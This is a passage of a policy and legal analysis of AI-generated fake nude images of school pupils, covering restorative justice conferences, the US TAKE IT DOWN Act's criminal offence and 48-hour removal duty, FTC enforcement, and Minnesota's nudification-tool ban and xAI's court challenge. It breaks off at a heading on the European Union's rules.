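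Women who participated said in the report that they had chosen the process freely and found it valuable. Four other women in the class did not want a restorative process. In an open letter to the university's president in January 2015, they said the university was pressuring them into one and discouraging a formal complaint. Both accounts can be true. Some women in a class may want to talk to the men while others want the university to investigate them, so a single process will not suit them all.

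The Dalhousie case is still weak evidence of how restorative justice would work in schools. The students were adults about to enter a profession, so the men had strong reasons to cooperate. The posts were crude, but they did not put a classmate's face on a naked body. The facilitators wrote the main account of their own work, and nobody seems to have compared the outcome with that of an ordinary disciplinary hearing.

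### Pressure on victims and power inside a school

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of restorative conferences for AI-generated sexual images, or for real intimate images shared without consent. *Addressing interpersonal harm in online gaming communities* (2022) explores restorative methods for online harm, but among game players, who may never meet. The case for conferences after a fake nude therefore rests on the trials with other offences and the few programmes for sexual offences.

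The most immediate worry is that victims will feel pressured to take part. A girl may know that if she refuses, a classmate will go to court. Her friends may want him to avoid a record, and the school may want the matter closed before reporters hear of it. Supporters of conferences answer that taking part is voluntary, but the letter from the Dalhousie women suggests that victims in a school of a few hundred pupils may still feel pressured to agree.

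A better safeguard is to let the girl decide separately whether the boy may enter the programme and whether she will meet him. In Make-it-Right, a victim could agree to let the teenager enter the programme without meeting him. The girl could do the same, and send a letter or a relative in her place. The person who asks her should have no stake in her answer, which rules out the principal and the boy's lawyer. She should also be able to change her mind on the day of the meeting.

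The boy's consent has limits too. Skinner and colleagues point out that a child may agree only to avoid a worse punishment, may not follow what is happening and may be easily led by adults. He also has to admit a serious offence before the meeting, so he should see a lawyer first. The prosecutor should also promise in writing not to use what he says if the conference fails.

Going to court also puts pressure on victims. Daly answers critics of conferences by pointing out that courts often give victims no finding, as in the 100 South Australian cases that were withdrawn or dismissed. Her comparison is weaker for generated images, because phones and platform records can prove what a young child's testimony could not. It applies better to a case like Radnor's, where the police had no pictures. An honest admission there would have given the girls more than the harassment charge did.

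Unequal power is harder to remedy. The boy may be popular and have friends who saw the picture and laughed, and the girl will still see them all at school whatever agreement he signs. The San Francisco trial offers little guidance because its victims were mostly adults who did not share a school with the offender. A facilitator can reduce the imbalance by meeting each side separately first, limiting whom the boy brings and letting the girl choose the place. Some victims in the studies that Skinner and colleagues reviewed found a meeting at the offender's home intimidating. A girl whose school ignored her first complaint may also find a meeting in the principal's office intimidating.

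The facilitator can also carry messages between the two without bringing them together, which is called shuttle mediation. This is less powerful than a meeting, but it is a sensible default if the girl fears retaliation. If the facilitator thinks her fear is well founded, the case should go to court and the school should keep the two apart.

School staff should not run the conference when their own conduct is in dispute. A principal who tells a girl not to ruin the boys' lives, as one in Utah allegedly did, could easily steer a victim towards forgiveness. Staff could still attend as participants and hear from the girl how the school's delay affected her.

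Cossins also feared that conferences would let serious offenders off lightly, out of public view. For minors, going to court is often no harsher and no more public. Youth courts usually sit in private. The Lancaster judge ordered six months of probation, about as long as Make-it-Right took, and did not require the boys to explain themselves. But when a conference ends in dismissal, the girl does not get an official finding, which some girls badly want.

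She does not always have to choose between a conference and court. In eight of the ten trials that Strang and colleagues reviewed, the conference was added to the ordinary process, and the average effect on reoffending was larger there than in the two trials where it replaced court. The difference was not statistically significant, but in a case as serious as Lancaster, holding the conference after the court's finding still looks like the better arrangement. The boys could not use it to avoid a finding, and any girl who wanted to question them could do so.

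### Copies of the image and large numbers of victims

A burglar can return a stolen bicycle or pay for a broken window, but a boy who makes a fake nude of a girl may not know how far it has spread, and his apology cannot delete it from other people's phones. A restorative conference will fail the girl if its organisers treat the signing of an agreement as the end of the matter.

Besides apologising, the boy can list everyone he sent the picture to, hand over his devices so that the police can preserve the evidence before anyone wipes them, and give the girl the account names and links she needs for removal requests. The agreement could commit him to help again if a copy reappears. Nobody should show the picture at the meeting or attach it to the agreement, since that would humiliate the girl again and might be a crime.

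Information of this kind may be worth more to the girl than the boy's remorse, because a list of recipients is useful to her even if he isn't sorry. Remorse is unreliable even in conferences about other offences. Daly found that sincere apologies were not typical in South Australian youth conferences, and Skinner and colleagues cite British research in which only about half of mediation agreements recorded a full or partial apology.

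The published trials mostly concern one offender and one victim, or small groups, but the Lancaster case had 59 victims, all girls. If each girl had her own two-hour conference, the meetings would take 118 hours, or about three working weeks, before any preparation, and the boys' apologies would become rote. A single meeting would be worse, because two 16-year-olds would face 59 victims and their parents, which is close to the public shaming that Braithwaite's theory warns against.

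Organisers could instead hold a few small conferences for the girls who want one, and collect written statements from the others. The Dalhousie process suggests that a large group can work through a shared harm, at least among adults. But Make-it-Right needed the victim's agreement before a teenager could enter, and with 59 victims that rule would let any one of them block what the other 58 wanted. It would be fairer to let the prosecutor continue with the charges that concern the girls who refuse, while the others meet the boys. The boys would then have less to gain from admitting anything, because they would still be going to court, which is another reason to hold conferences after the court's finding in the largest cases.

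### Companies outside the conference

Even a well-run conference deals only with the people who attend. The boy answers for making and sharing the picture, his parents may answer for their supervision, and a thoughtful facilitator may ask what the school could have done. The company that produced the image, the app store that supplied the tool and the platform that carried the result take no part, and they can continue to serve other boys.

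A restorative justice conference can make it harder to hold the tool's maker responsible, because once a prosecutor drops the case, the police have less reason to find out which tool the boy used or to demand records from the company. The Lancaster families had to sue without knowing whose software had made the pictures, though the boys could presumably have told them.

An agreement could fill that gap by requiring the boy to name the tool, say how he found it and hand over any receipts. It would need careful drafting, because boys will speak less freely if a lawyer may later read the notes. Make-it-Right's coordinators promised not to give the prosecutor anything that could hurt a teenager. A short signed statement about the tool, separate from the rest of the conference, would be a workable compromise. The girl could use it against the company but not against the boy.

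She would still need a court or regulator willing to act on it. She would also need one for copies on a public website, because the boy can ask for their removal but only the company that runs the site can take them down.

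## The Take It Down Act and the 48-hour removal duty

Since May 2026, many platforms in the United States have had 48 hours to take down an intimate image once the person in it asks. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, created this duty and gave platforms a year to prepare. It also made publishing such images a federal crime, effective upon signing.

School cases helped bring about the law. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, traces it to fake nudes that classmates made of two high school students in October 2023. The students' families called for federal action at a hearing in June 2024. The Act puts no duty on schools, although victims' families later hoped it would give schools a framework for such incidents, according to Education Week (2025).

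### What the crime covers

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to use an online service to "knowingly publish" certain intimate images of an identifiable person. An image is intimate if it shows bare genitals, a bare female nipple or a sexual act. This definition covers a fake that only shows a girl naked, even if it is not lascivious enough to fall under the child pornography statutes, but not a fake of her in a bikini.

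Congress wrote separate offences for real images and for "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate image that was made or altered with AI or other technology and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. A crude fake may therefore fall outside the offence, even if it humiliates a girl in front of her class.

| | Adult in the image | Minor in the image |
|---|---|---|
| What a prosecutor must prove about a published forgery, besides knowing publication | No consent; not voluntarily exposed in public; not a matter of public concern; intent to harm, or actual harm | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire |
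| Maximum prison term for publishing | 2 years | 3 years |
| Maximum for threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Maximum for threatening to publish a forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

The court must also order a convicted publisher to pay restitution and to forfeit the images and any device used to publish them.

The Take It Down Act's offence does not apply to an image that already counts as child pornography under the older federal statutes, which carry much longer sentences. In school cases, it therefore mainly extends federal criminal law to fakes that show nudity but nothing more explicit. A boy charged under the Act could in theory argue that his picture was too explicit for it, but he would risk a heavier charge.

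The Act does not criminalize making an image without publishing it. It therefore does not cover a boy who keeps the picture on his phone, as about a quarter of the makers in Thorn's small sample did. It probably also does not cover a boy who shows people the picture on his phone in the school corridor, since he is not using an online service to show it.

Congress did not define "publish". A court using the dictionary meaning could decide that sending a direct message to one person is not publishing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis for members of Congress. At least one federal court has taken a broader view of Twitter's direct messages, in a case about another section of the same statute. Judges may resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so a boy who sent a fake to one friend would have a serious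 defence, though a much weaker one if he posted it in a group chat with half the class.

### Publishers under 18

The offence applies to "any person", with no exception for age. In the sexting cases, the highest courts of Washington and Maryland read "person" to include minors, and a federal court would probably do the same. Unlike the laws in those cases, the Act exempts people who publish images of themselves, so S.K. could not have been charged under it for sending her own video, although the older laws would still apply.

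The Act also exempts a disclosure reasonably intended to help the person pictured. This exemption would protect a friend who sends a girl a screenshot to warn her, as a friend of one Spanish victim did. It too protects only against charges under this Act.

Federal courts rarely try minors. Before bringing such a case, the Justice Department must normally certify that the state courts cannot or will not take it, that the state lacks suitable programmes for the minor, or that the offence is a serious violent or drug crime of substantial federal interest. Publishing a fake nude is neither a violent crime nor a drug crime, and most states have courts and programmes for young offenders. A 15-year-old who publishes one will therefore almost always go before a juvenile court under state law. The federal offence matters more for pupils who have turned 18.

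As with Spain's proposed offence, a teenager could deny the required intent by saying he only meant a joke. A prosecutor can reply that the joke was to humiliate the girl. If boys swap pictures purely for their own enjoyment, the wording about sexual desire probably covers them.

The publicly known defendants are all adults. James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Ohio, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, and had put the faces of local boys into sexual videos. In September a court sentenced him to 15 years, as 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported. It is hard to tell how much of that sentence was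 for the new offence, because he had also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse.

Prosecutors in New York charged two more men, aged 51 and 20, in May 2026. They allege that the men posted albums of fakes depicting about 90 and 50 women respectively, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. The victims included celebrities and, in the younger man's case, women who were not public figures. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted. No case against a minor seems to be public, but federal juvenile proceedings are usually closed.

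### What a platform must do

The rest of the Act sets up a notice-and-takedown system, in which a platform must remove content after a valid request but has no general duty to search for it. The system covers any website, online service or app that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for its users' content, including messages, images and games. It also covers any site that publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of its business. The Act exempts email, broadband providers and sites that mainly show content they choose themselves.

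Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, two privacy specialists, think the test applies to each service separately, so a company may have to comply for its chat forum even if its main business is something else. A school's internal messaging system may not be covered, because it arguably doesn't serve the public.

The girl in the picture, or someone she authorises, such as a parent, must make the request in writing. It must contain:

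- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant details;
- contact details.

She does not need a police report. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, points out that it is still uncertain how much effort is reasonable. The United Kingdom has also chosen a 48-hour limit for its own removal duty.

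A platform that removes an image in good faith, on facts that make unlawful publication apparent, is not liable for the removal even if the image turns out to be lawful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can go to court to seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation from a platform that fails to comply reasonably. The total depends on how the agency counts violations. If a platform ignored one request from each of the 59 girls in the Lancaster case, and each counted as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.1 million. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the sum for a large platform could be staggering if every view of an image counted separately.

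Civil penalties go to the government. The Act does not let the girl sue the platform herself, so if the platform ignores her removal request, she depends on the FTC to take action.

The removal section is unclear about whether platforms must remove AI-generated images. It refers only to "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal section uses both that term and "digital forgeries". According to the Congressional Research Service, a court could infer from this difference that platforms need to remove only real images. The FTC's view that the duty also covers fakes is the more natural reading, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction and the criminal section adds the word "authentic" when it means real images. The FTC's reading also fits the reason Congress acted.

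Platforms may also invoke Section 230, because the Act does not say how the removal duty relates to it. The FTC could respond that Congress implicitly set Section 230 aside for this duty. Nobody knows how a court would rule, but if Section 230 blocked enforcement, platforms could ignore removal requests without legal consequences, and judges usually try to avoid interpretations that would make a new law pointless.

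### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC began with letters from its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to 15 companies in the week before the deadline. The recipients included social networks and messaging services such as TikTok, Snapchat, Discord and X, the dating companies Match Group and Bumble, and large technology companies such as Apple and Microsoft. In its *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, the FTC told them to give each request a tracking number and to tell the requester whether the image had been removed and, if not, why. The letters could also help the FTC win civil penalties. It must generally show that a company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unlawful, and a company that received a letter can hardly claim ignorance.

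On May 19, 2026, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or provide no way to make them. The next day, the FTC (2026) warned 12 companies that offer nudification tools. In September, it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which advises victims to complain if 48 hours pass without a removal or a reply.

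As of early December 2026, the FTC does not seem to have sued any platform over the removal duty. The closest case, which the FTC (2026) announced in October, is against Digital Forensics, a firm that sold help to victims of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). The agency accuses the firm of misleading victims into believing that it would identify the criminals and end the attacks, and a court has temporarily halted the firm's activities. The suit may protect teenagers and their parents from wasting money, but it does not test the 48-hour rule.

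Half a year is not a long time for a federal agency to go without suing, and some platforms may have improved their procedures to avoid a lawsuit. But there seem to be no public figures on how many requests platforms receive or how many they meet on time. After Strahler's guilty plea, Senator Ted Cruz, one of the Act's sponsors, said that "Big Tech can no longer turn a blind eye", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction*. The conviction came before the platforms' removal duty began, so it is not evidence of whether they comply.

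### A fake nude in a group chat

Suppose a boy posts a fake nude of a classmate in a private chat with 30 other pupils. The girl is not in the chat, but a friend tells her about it. The FTC's guidance lists messaging services among the platforms the Act covers, and mentions messages as a place where intimate images may appear. The FTC also says that people without an account must be able to request removal. The girl can therefore make a request if she can say where the picture is. The chat's name, the sender's username and the time of the post might be enough. Her friend can supply these details without copying the picture, which is safer for both of them.

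The 48 hours start when the platform receives the request. If a boy posts a picture on Friday afternoon and the girl it depicts asks for its removal that evening, it might stay up until Sunday evening. By then most of the class could have seen it. A disappearing story, the most common way of sharing in the Common Sense Media survey, often lasts only 24 hours and can vanish before the deadline. The duty helps most with images that would otherwise stay online for months, such as those on pornographic sites, and least with sharing at school in the first few hours.

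Copies are harder to deal with. Platforms usually find them by hashing, which turns a file into a short code called a hash. Software stores the hash of the removed picture and compares it with the hashes of other files on the service. A cryptographic hash matches only exact duplicates, because changing even one pixel produces a completely different code. A perceptual hash summarises visual features, such as the pattern of light and dark areas, so similar pictures get similar codes. The platform decides how close two codes must be to count as a match. A loose threshold catches more altered copies but also wrongly flags more innocent pictures, which someone may have to check.

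The Act requires only the removal of "known identical copies". If another pupil adds a caption to the picture, the new version is not strictly identical, and the girl may have to send a second request. A court might treat a resized copy as identical because it looks the same, but the wording does not settle this. The Act also leaves unclear how far a platform must look for copies it doesn't yet know about. The FTC tells companies that they must find duplicates and that victims need not report each one, which seems to go further than the word "known" suggests. This reading helps victims and adds little expense for a service that already uses hashing.

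Blocking later uploads would help a victim more than removing one post, but the FTC only recommends it. The FTC also suggests that platforms share hashes of minors' images with a service run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child abuse material. Other companies can then recognise these images without receiving them. The service is also called Take It Down, though it is older than the Act. StopNCII is a similar service for adults. Victims can also create a hash on their own device, but they need the file, which a girl who has only heard about a fake may not have. The platform that removes the image has the file, so it should share the hash. Congress could reasonably have required this for images of minors.

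The Act's removal duty applies to platforms, so it does not cover a copy saved on a classmate's phone. Police can seize the phone, a court can order its owner to delete the picture, or the owner can agree to delete it in a restorative conference. If he posts it again, the girl pictured can make a new removal request.

A girl who has heard only a rumour, like those in Radnor, is even worse off, because she cannot make a valid request without information about where the image is. No platform has to search for it on her behalf. The police or the school would first have to find out which app the boy used.

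### False requests, encryption and selective enforcement

Miers, a legal scholar, accepts that such images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The financial incentives support part of her criticism. A platform risks $53,088 if it wrongly leaves an image up, and usually nothing if it wrongly takes one down, so a moderator with hundreds of requests and little time will tend to remove whatever people complain about. Someone could exploit this to suppress a lawful picture, such as a news photograph or the work of an adult performer who agreed to its publication.

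Since 1998, American copyright law has used a notice-and-takedown system that lets users object to removals and makes people liable for knowingly false notices. The Take It Down Act has neither safeguard. Its defenders can point out that a request needs a signature and a statement of good faith, that the duty covers only intimate images, and that a two-week dispute procedure would be useless to a girl whose picture is spreading. The last point is strong, but it does not rule out an appeal after removal, which Congress could add for images of adults, along with penalties for deliberate lies. Platforms should never restore a sexual image of a minor while an appeal is pending, and there is hardly ever a lawful reason to restore one at all.

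Over-removal is also the most likely ground for a constitutional challenge. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent, so the criminal part of the Act has a fairly good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. Those state laws mostly lacked a removal system, so the rulings offer less support for the platforms' duty to remove images.

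End-to-end encrypted messaging poses a different problem, because the company cannot look for the picture on its servers. The Act exempts email but does not mention encrypted chats. Critics fear that companies will weaken encryption, or scan pictures on users' phones, to ensure they comply. Companies have a reasonable defence for not doing so, because the Act penalises only a failure to comply "reasonably" and requires only reasonable efforts to find copies. If a member of the chat reports the picture, the company may be able to act on that report and on the sender's account without reading anything else. It would be sensible for the FTC to say that this is enough. Its published guidance covers messaging services but does not explain what encrypted ones should do, so a small company with no lawyers may guess wrong.

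The FTC also decides which platforms to pursue, and it answers to a president with strong views about many of them. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. The remark may have been a joke, and the Act gives no direct power over political criticism because a valid request must concern an intimate image. The FTC could still investigate a critical platform thoroughly and leave a friendly one alone. So far there is little sign of this. Ferguson sent the reminder to large companies of many kinds, and the first warnings went to nudification sites, which have little political support. With no lawsuits yet, it is too early to judge. Publishing regular figures on complaints and investigations for each platform would make favouritism easier to spot and show victims which companies respond to them.

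### What the Act asks of tool makers

The Act does not require a tool maker to refuse a request for a fake nude, check a user's age or test a model before release. The FTC's warnings to nudification companies concern a narrower fault, the lack of a way to request removal. In the letter, the FTC (2026) says its staff have reason to believe that the site is a covered platform and that it has no such process, but adds that the letter is not a formal finding. It asks the company to get in touch within 48 hours.

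The FTC's theory works best against a site that displays its users' pictures in a public gallery, but many tools return the result only to the customer. The agency could argue that such a tool "makes available" non-consensual images as its regular business, but the company could fairly reply that it publishes nothing. Even if the FTC won, the girl would gain little, because she rarely knows which tool the boy used, and deleting the picture from the company's servers would leave the copy on his phone.

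A company could be criminally liable if it knowingly publishes a forgery itself. For images of minors, the prosecutor would also have to prove that the company intended to degrade the minor or to arouse someone. A prosecutor may be able to prove this against the operator of a site that advertises fake nudes and posts examples of real people. It is much harder to prove against the maker of a general image generator whose staff never saw the picture. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone, and the Justice Department mentions no action against any of their makers in its account of his case.

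Some companies run both a generator and a social network. The Act requires them to remove a reported fake from the network but doesn't stop the generator from producing new ones. A nudification site could also add a removal form, answer every request on time and still sell fake nudes. Minnesota has tried to close this gap by regulating the tools themselves.

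## Minnesota's ban on nudification tools and xAI's challenge to it

Minnesota was the first state to ban companies from offering tools that make realistic fake nudes of real people. The law took effect on August 1, 2026. Two months later a federal appeals court put it on hold at the request of xAI, the company behind Grok.

The House passed the bill by 132 votes to 1 and the Senate by 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota House's *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). In February, three women had told a House committee that a man they trusted had made AI fakes of them and dozens of others. One warned that a 12-year-old could fake a classmate "in the time it takes to walk between classes". The state quotes that testimony in its main court filing, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for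 a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

### What the law forbids

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating a picture or video of an identifiable person so that it shows an "intimate part" that the original did not show. The result must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to the person depicted. People are identifiable if they or anyone else can recognise them, or if personal information appears with the picture.

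The ban takes its list of intimate parts from Minnesota's older law on sexual offences: the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. This makes it much broader than the Take It Down Act, which doesn't cover a fake of a girl in a bikini. The state accepts that the ban applies when a tool realistically alters a photo of a fully clothed person to show them in a skimpy swimsuit. That would matter in a case like Radnor's, where the boy admitted only to bikini videos.

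Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" it to nudify a picture, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. Nobody may advertise or promote such a service. The law does not mention knowledge, intent, consent, or the age of the user or the person pictured. A company therefore has the same duty whether the user is a minor or an adult, even if a minor lied about their age.

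The law exempts tools that require "technical skill", defined as substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment by a human creator. Someone skilled at manual photo editing can therefore still make a fake nude image of a classmate without anyone breaking this law. Many editing programs now combine manual tools with one-click AI features, and the exemption would probably cover only the manual tools.

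The person pictured can sue for up to three times her actual damages, including mental anguish, and for punitive damages, legal fees and a court order to stop. If a Minnesota girl's therapy and other losses came to $10,000, she could recover up to $30,000 before any punitive damages. She can sue in her home county.

The attorney general can also seek civil penalties of up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use", so ten uses by one customer could cost the company up to $5 million. The $500,000 maximum is more than nine times the Take It Down Act's. The money pays for services to crime victims in general. According to Davis and Pampuch's *Nudification technology* (2026), a later act changed which state account receives it.

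The last clause leaves Section 230 unchanged. Minnesota could not change a federal law anyway, but the clause requires judges to read the ban consistently with it. This helps companies that carry other people's apps or advertisements more than it helps a company whose own model makes the picture.

| Party | Position under the Minnesota law |
|---|---|
| Operator of a nudification site | Covered |
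| Company running a general image generator on its own servers | Covered each time a user succeeds |
| Developer of an open model | Covered if it still "owns or controls" the software after release, which is uncertain |
| App store listing another company's tool | Probably not covered, unless a listing counts as promotion |
| Social network running a tool's advertisements | Covered by the advertising ban, though Section 230 may protect it |
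| Young user | No duty as a user |

The definition concerns skill in shaping the picture, so an open-model developer who points to the technical skill needed to set up the software has a weak argument. Someone who has spent an afternoon installing a model may still need only one click to make a fake.

The boy who makes the picture is still subject to other laws, such as those on child pornography. Only the advertising ban in Minnesota's law might apply to him. It covers any "person", and a pupil who urges his group chat to try an app is arguably promoting it. Legislators were probably thinking of businesses, and pursuing him under the ban would be a poor use of the law.

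### xAI's free speech argument

xAI sued the attorney general, Keith Ellison, on July 27, five days before the law took effect. The company accepts that the state has a compelling interest in stopping non-consensual fake nudes. It objects that the law bans much else, including realistic pictures of shirtless men and people in swimwear. One of its examples is an AI picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. Fortune (2026) reported two further complaints, that the law covers pictures people agree to or make of themselves, and that it has no safe harbour for companies that try in good faith to prevent abuse.

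These are First Amendment arguments. Section 230 and vagueness do not seem to have played a part in xAI's request to block the law, since the state's 39-page answer addresses only free speech on the constitutional merits. Elon Musk's social network X raised both in an earlier challenge to Minnesota's separate ban on election deepfakes, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). A vagueness claim against the nudification ban would have some force on the skill exception. A user who spends an hour rewording requests exercises some judgment, and the law does not make clear how much is "substantial".

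The state answers that xAI has no free speech interest of its own, because it supplies a tool and its users make the pictures. It also argues that xAI cannot assert those users' free speech interests, because xAI forbids them to nudify people and has even sued some of them. The state compares the ban to a law against selling lock picks, which does not restrict reading even if some buyers want to break into bookshops. It argues that the ban regulates what a product can do, so a court should apply intermediate scrutiny. The state would then have to show that the law serves a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally faces strict scrutiny, which requires the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim.

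The lock-pick comparison is the weakest part of the state's case. Whether a use of Grok was unlawful depends on what the picture shows, so the law looks like a restriction on content. The Supreme Court has also protected the means of producing speech, striking down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper in a 1983 case that xAI cites. The state replies that the newspaper was itself speaking. That is a fair distinction, but a court might still find that banning a drawing tool burdens the people who draw with it.

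The state is more convincing on satire, up to a point. A picture falls under the ban only if a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person shown, which excludes most obvious jokes. But the test applies only to the body part, so a realistic picture of a governor bare-chested in a boxing ring could meet it even if everyone knows the fight never happened.

On consent, the state argues that an adult who wants a nude picture can take one. That does not help a patient who wants a surgeon's software to show her, from a clothed photo, how her chest might look after an operation. An exception for consenting adults would not reduce protection for girls in school cases, because a minor's consent would not count.

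The legislature had a model for a narrower law. In State v. Casillas (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on sharing private sexual images without consent, even under strict scrutiny. That law required intent and a lack of consent, and it listed exceptions. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticises the legislature for ignoring the guidance in Casillas. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota had supported an earlier version of the nudification bill but opposed the final one because it thought the bill struck the wrong balance between free speech and victims' remedies.

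These objections mostly concern adults. For pictures of minors, the state relies on Ferber. The appeal is before the Eighth Circuit, which doubted in Anderson that Ferber covers composite images but upheld the federal law anyway, so a ban limited to sexual images of minors would probably survive there. Minnesota's law also covers images of inner thighs and of consenting adults, and xAI has challenged it as a whole. To win on that basis, the company must show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. The state points out that xAI has offered a few examples and no figures. If xAI wins anyway, girls could lose the law's protection because of how it treats adults.

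### Whether a general image tool can comply

No filter will catch every attempt to misuse a general image generator. If users make 10,000 attempts to nudify someone and the filters stop 99.9% of them, ten pictures get through and the company faces a penalty of up to $5 million. In xAI's own example, a business whose users make 100,000 such pictures faces a maximum penalty of $50 billion.

xAI's best argument from the text of the law rests on the verb "allow". A court could decide that a company allows only what it knows about or tolerates, just as a shopkeeper who locks the door has not allowed a burglary. But the second prohibition, on nudifying a picture for a user, does not contain that verb. Because xAI's generator makes the picture on the company's own servers, a lenient reading of "allow" might help xAI less than it helps the seller of an app that runs on the customer's phone.

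The state could have suggested a lenient reading of the law to the court, but instead it defended liability without fault, arguing that xAI evidently knows how to identify illegal uses. The company says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports to the national clearing house. Those figures damage xAI's case less than the state suggests, because catching a user afterwards is easier than refusing every bad request in advance.

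The state's better reply is xAI's own sworn statement that it can selectively disable the image-editing feature. A company that cannot filter reliably can stop Minnesotans from editing photos of people. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had told the court it would have "no practical choice" but to restrict editing, and that it changed Grok in the state before the September ruling. So a general tool can come close to complying, but only by also blocking lawful edits such as restoring a family photograph. The objection then becomes that compliance restricts too much lawful speech, rather than that it is impossible.

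That version of the argument has support in Smith v. California (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court feared that sellers would stock only what they had read, and the public would lose access to lawful books. An AI company facing a $500,000 penalty for each failure has a similar reason to withdraw lawful features. The comparison is imperfect because xAI's model makes the pictures, while the bookseller had not written the books, and because Minnesota's penalty is civil, while the bookseller could have gone to jail. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) writes that the appeal may settle what state of mind the Constitution requires before an AI company is liable.

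The $500,000 is a maximum, and a sensible attorney general would not seek it from a careful company over one failure, but a company cannot rely on that because the next attorney general may be less sensible. It would be better to let makers of general tools defend themselves by proving that they had effective safeguards, which are also the test under the European Union's ban. This defence need not protect careless companies. The attorney general cites an estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after X launched its editing feature, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, and no court should accept that a tool with that record had effective safeguards.

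### What the courts have decided

Judge Donovan Frank has ruled against xAI twice, both times without deciding whether the law is constitutional. On July 31 he refused an emergency order because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill (Frank, *Order*, 2026). On September 4 he refused to block the law while the lawsuit proceeds. He found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm, and that its delay "strongly suggests" there was none. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply" towards the state (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later in the case (MPR News, 2026).

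The Justice Department had filed a statement in August arguing that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether Frank should block the law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Headlines that described the department as "backing" xAI were right about its sympathies but overstated its support for the company's request.

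xAI appealed, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit halted the law while the appeal continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) noted. Judges normally consider a company's chances of winning before they grant such an order, so they probably took at least one of xAI's arguments seriously. The appeal was still pending in early November, and no decision seems to have followed since. The state has separately asked Frank to dismiss the suit.

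The scope of the pause is also unclear. News reports describe the whole law as on hold, but xAI originally asked Frank to stop the state from enforcing it "against xAI". If the appeals court granted only that request, Ellison could still pursue sites built for nudification. Ellison is also the only defendant, so the order may not prevent a girl from suing a tool maker herself, though a lawyer would have to warn her that the law might not survive the appeal.

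The law had an uneven effect in the two months before the pause. Grok changed, while some other apps went on making explicit pictures, according to FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*. An anonymous operator abroad has less to fear from the law than a large American company with lawyers and assets to protect, because Minnesota may never collect the penalty. A clear duty on app stores might have reached more of the tools that pupils use.

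### Laws in other states

By June 2026, 48 states had laws against non-consensual deepfakes, AI-generated CSAM or both, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology*. Most of these laws punish people who make or share the images. Texas and California also have laws aimed at operators of nudification services, and Florida and Utah require platforms to remove intimate images on request. California's law extends to businesses that knowingly help such a service operate. This knowledge requirement makes the law easier to defend on free speech grounds than Minnesota's, but harder to use against a company that never looks at what its customers make.

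No other state appears to have copied Minnesota's ban in full. Legislators elsewhere have good reason to wait for the Eighth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in seven states, from Arkansas to North Dakota. A state that wants to act sooner could pass a narrower ban covering only sexual images of minors and of adults who have not consented, with a defence for makers of general tools that have safeguards. Such a law would still cover nearly every fake nude in the school cases.

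## The European Union's ban on image generators without safeguards

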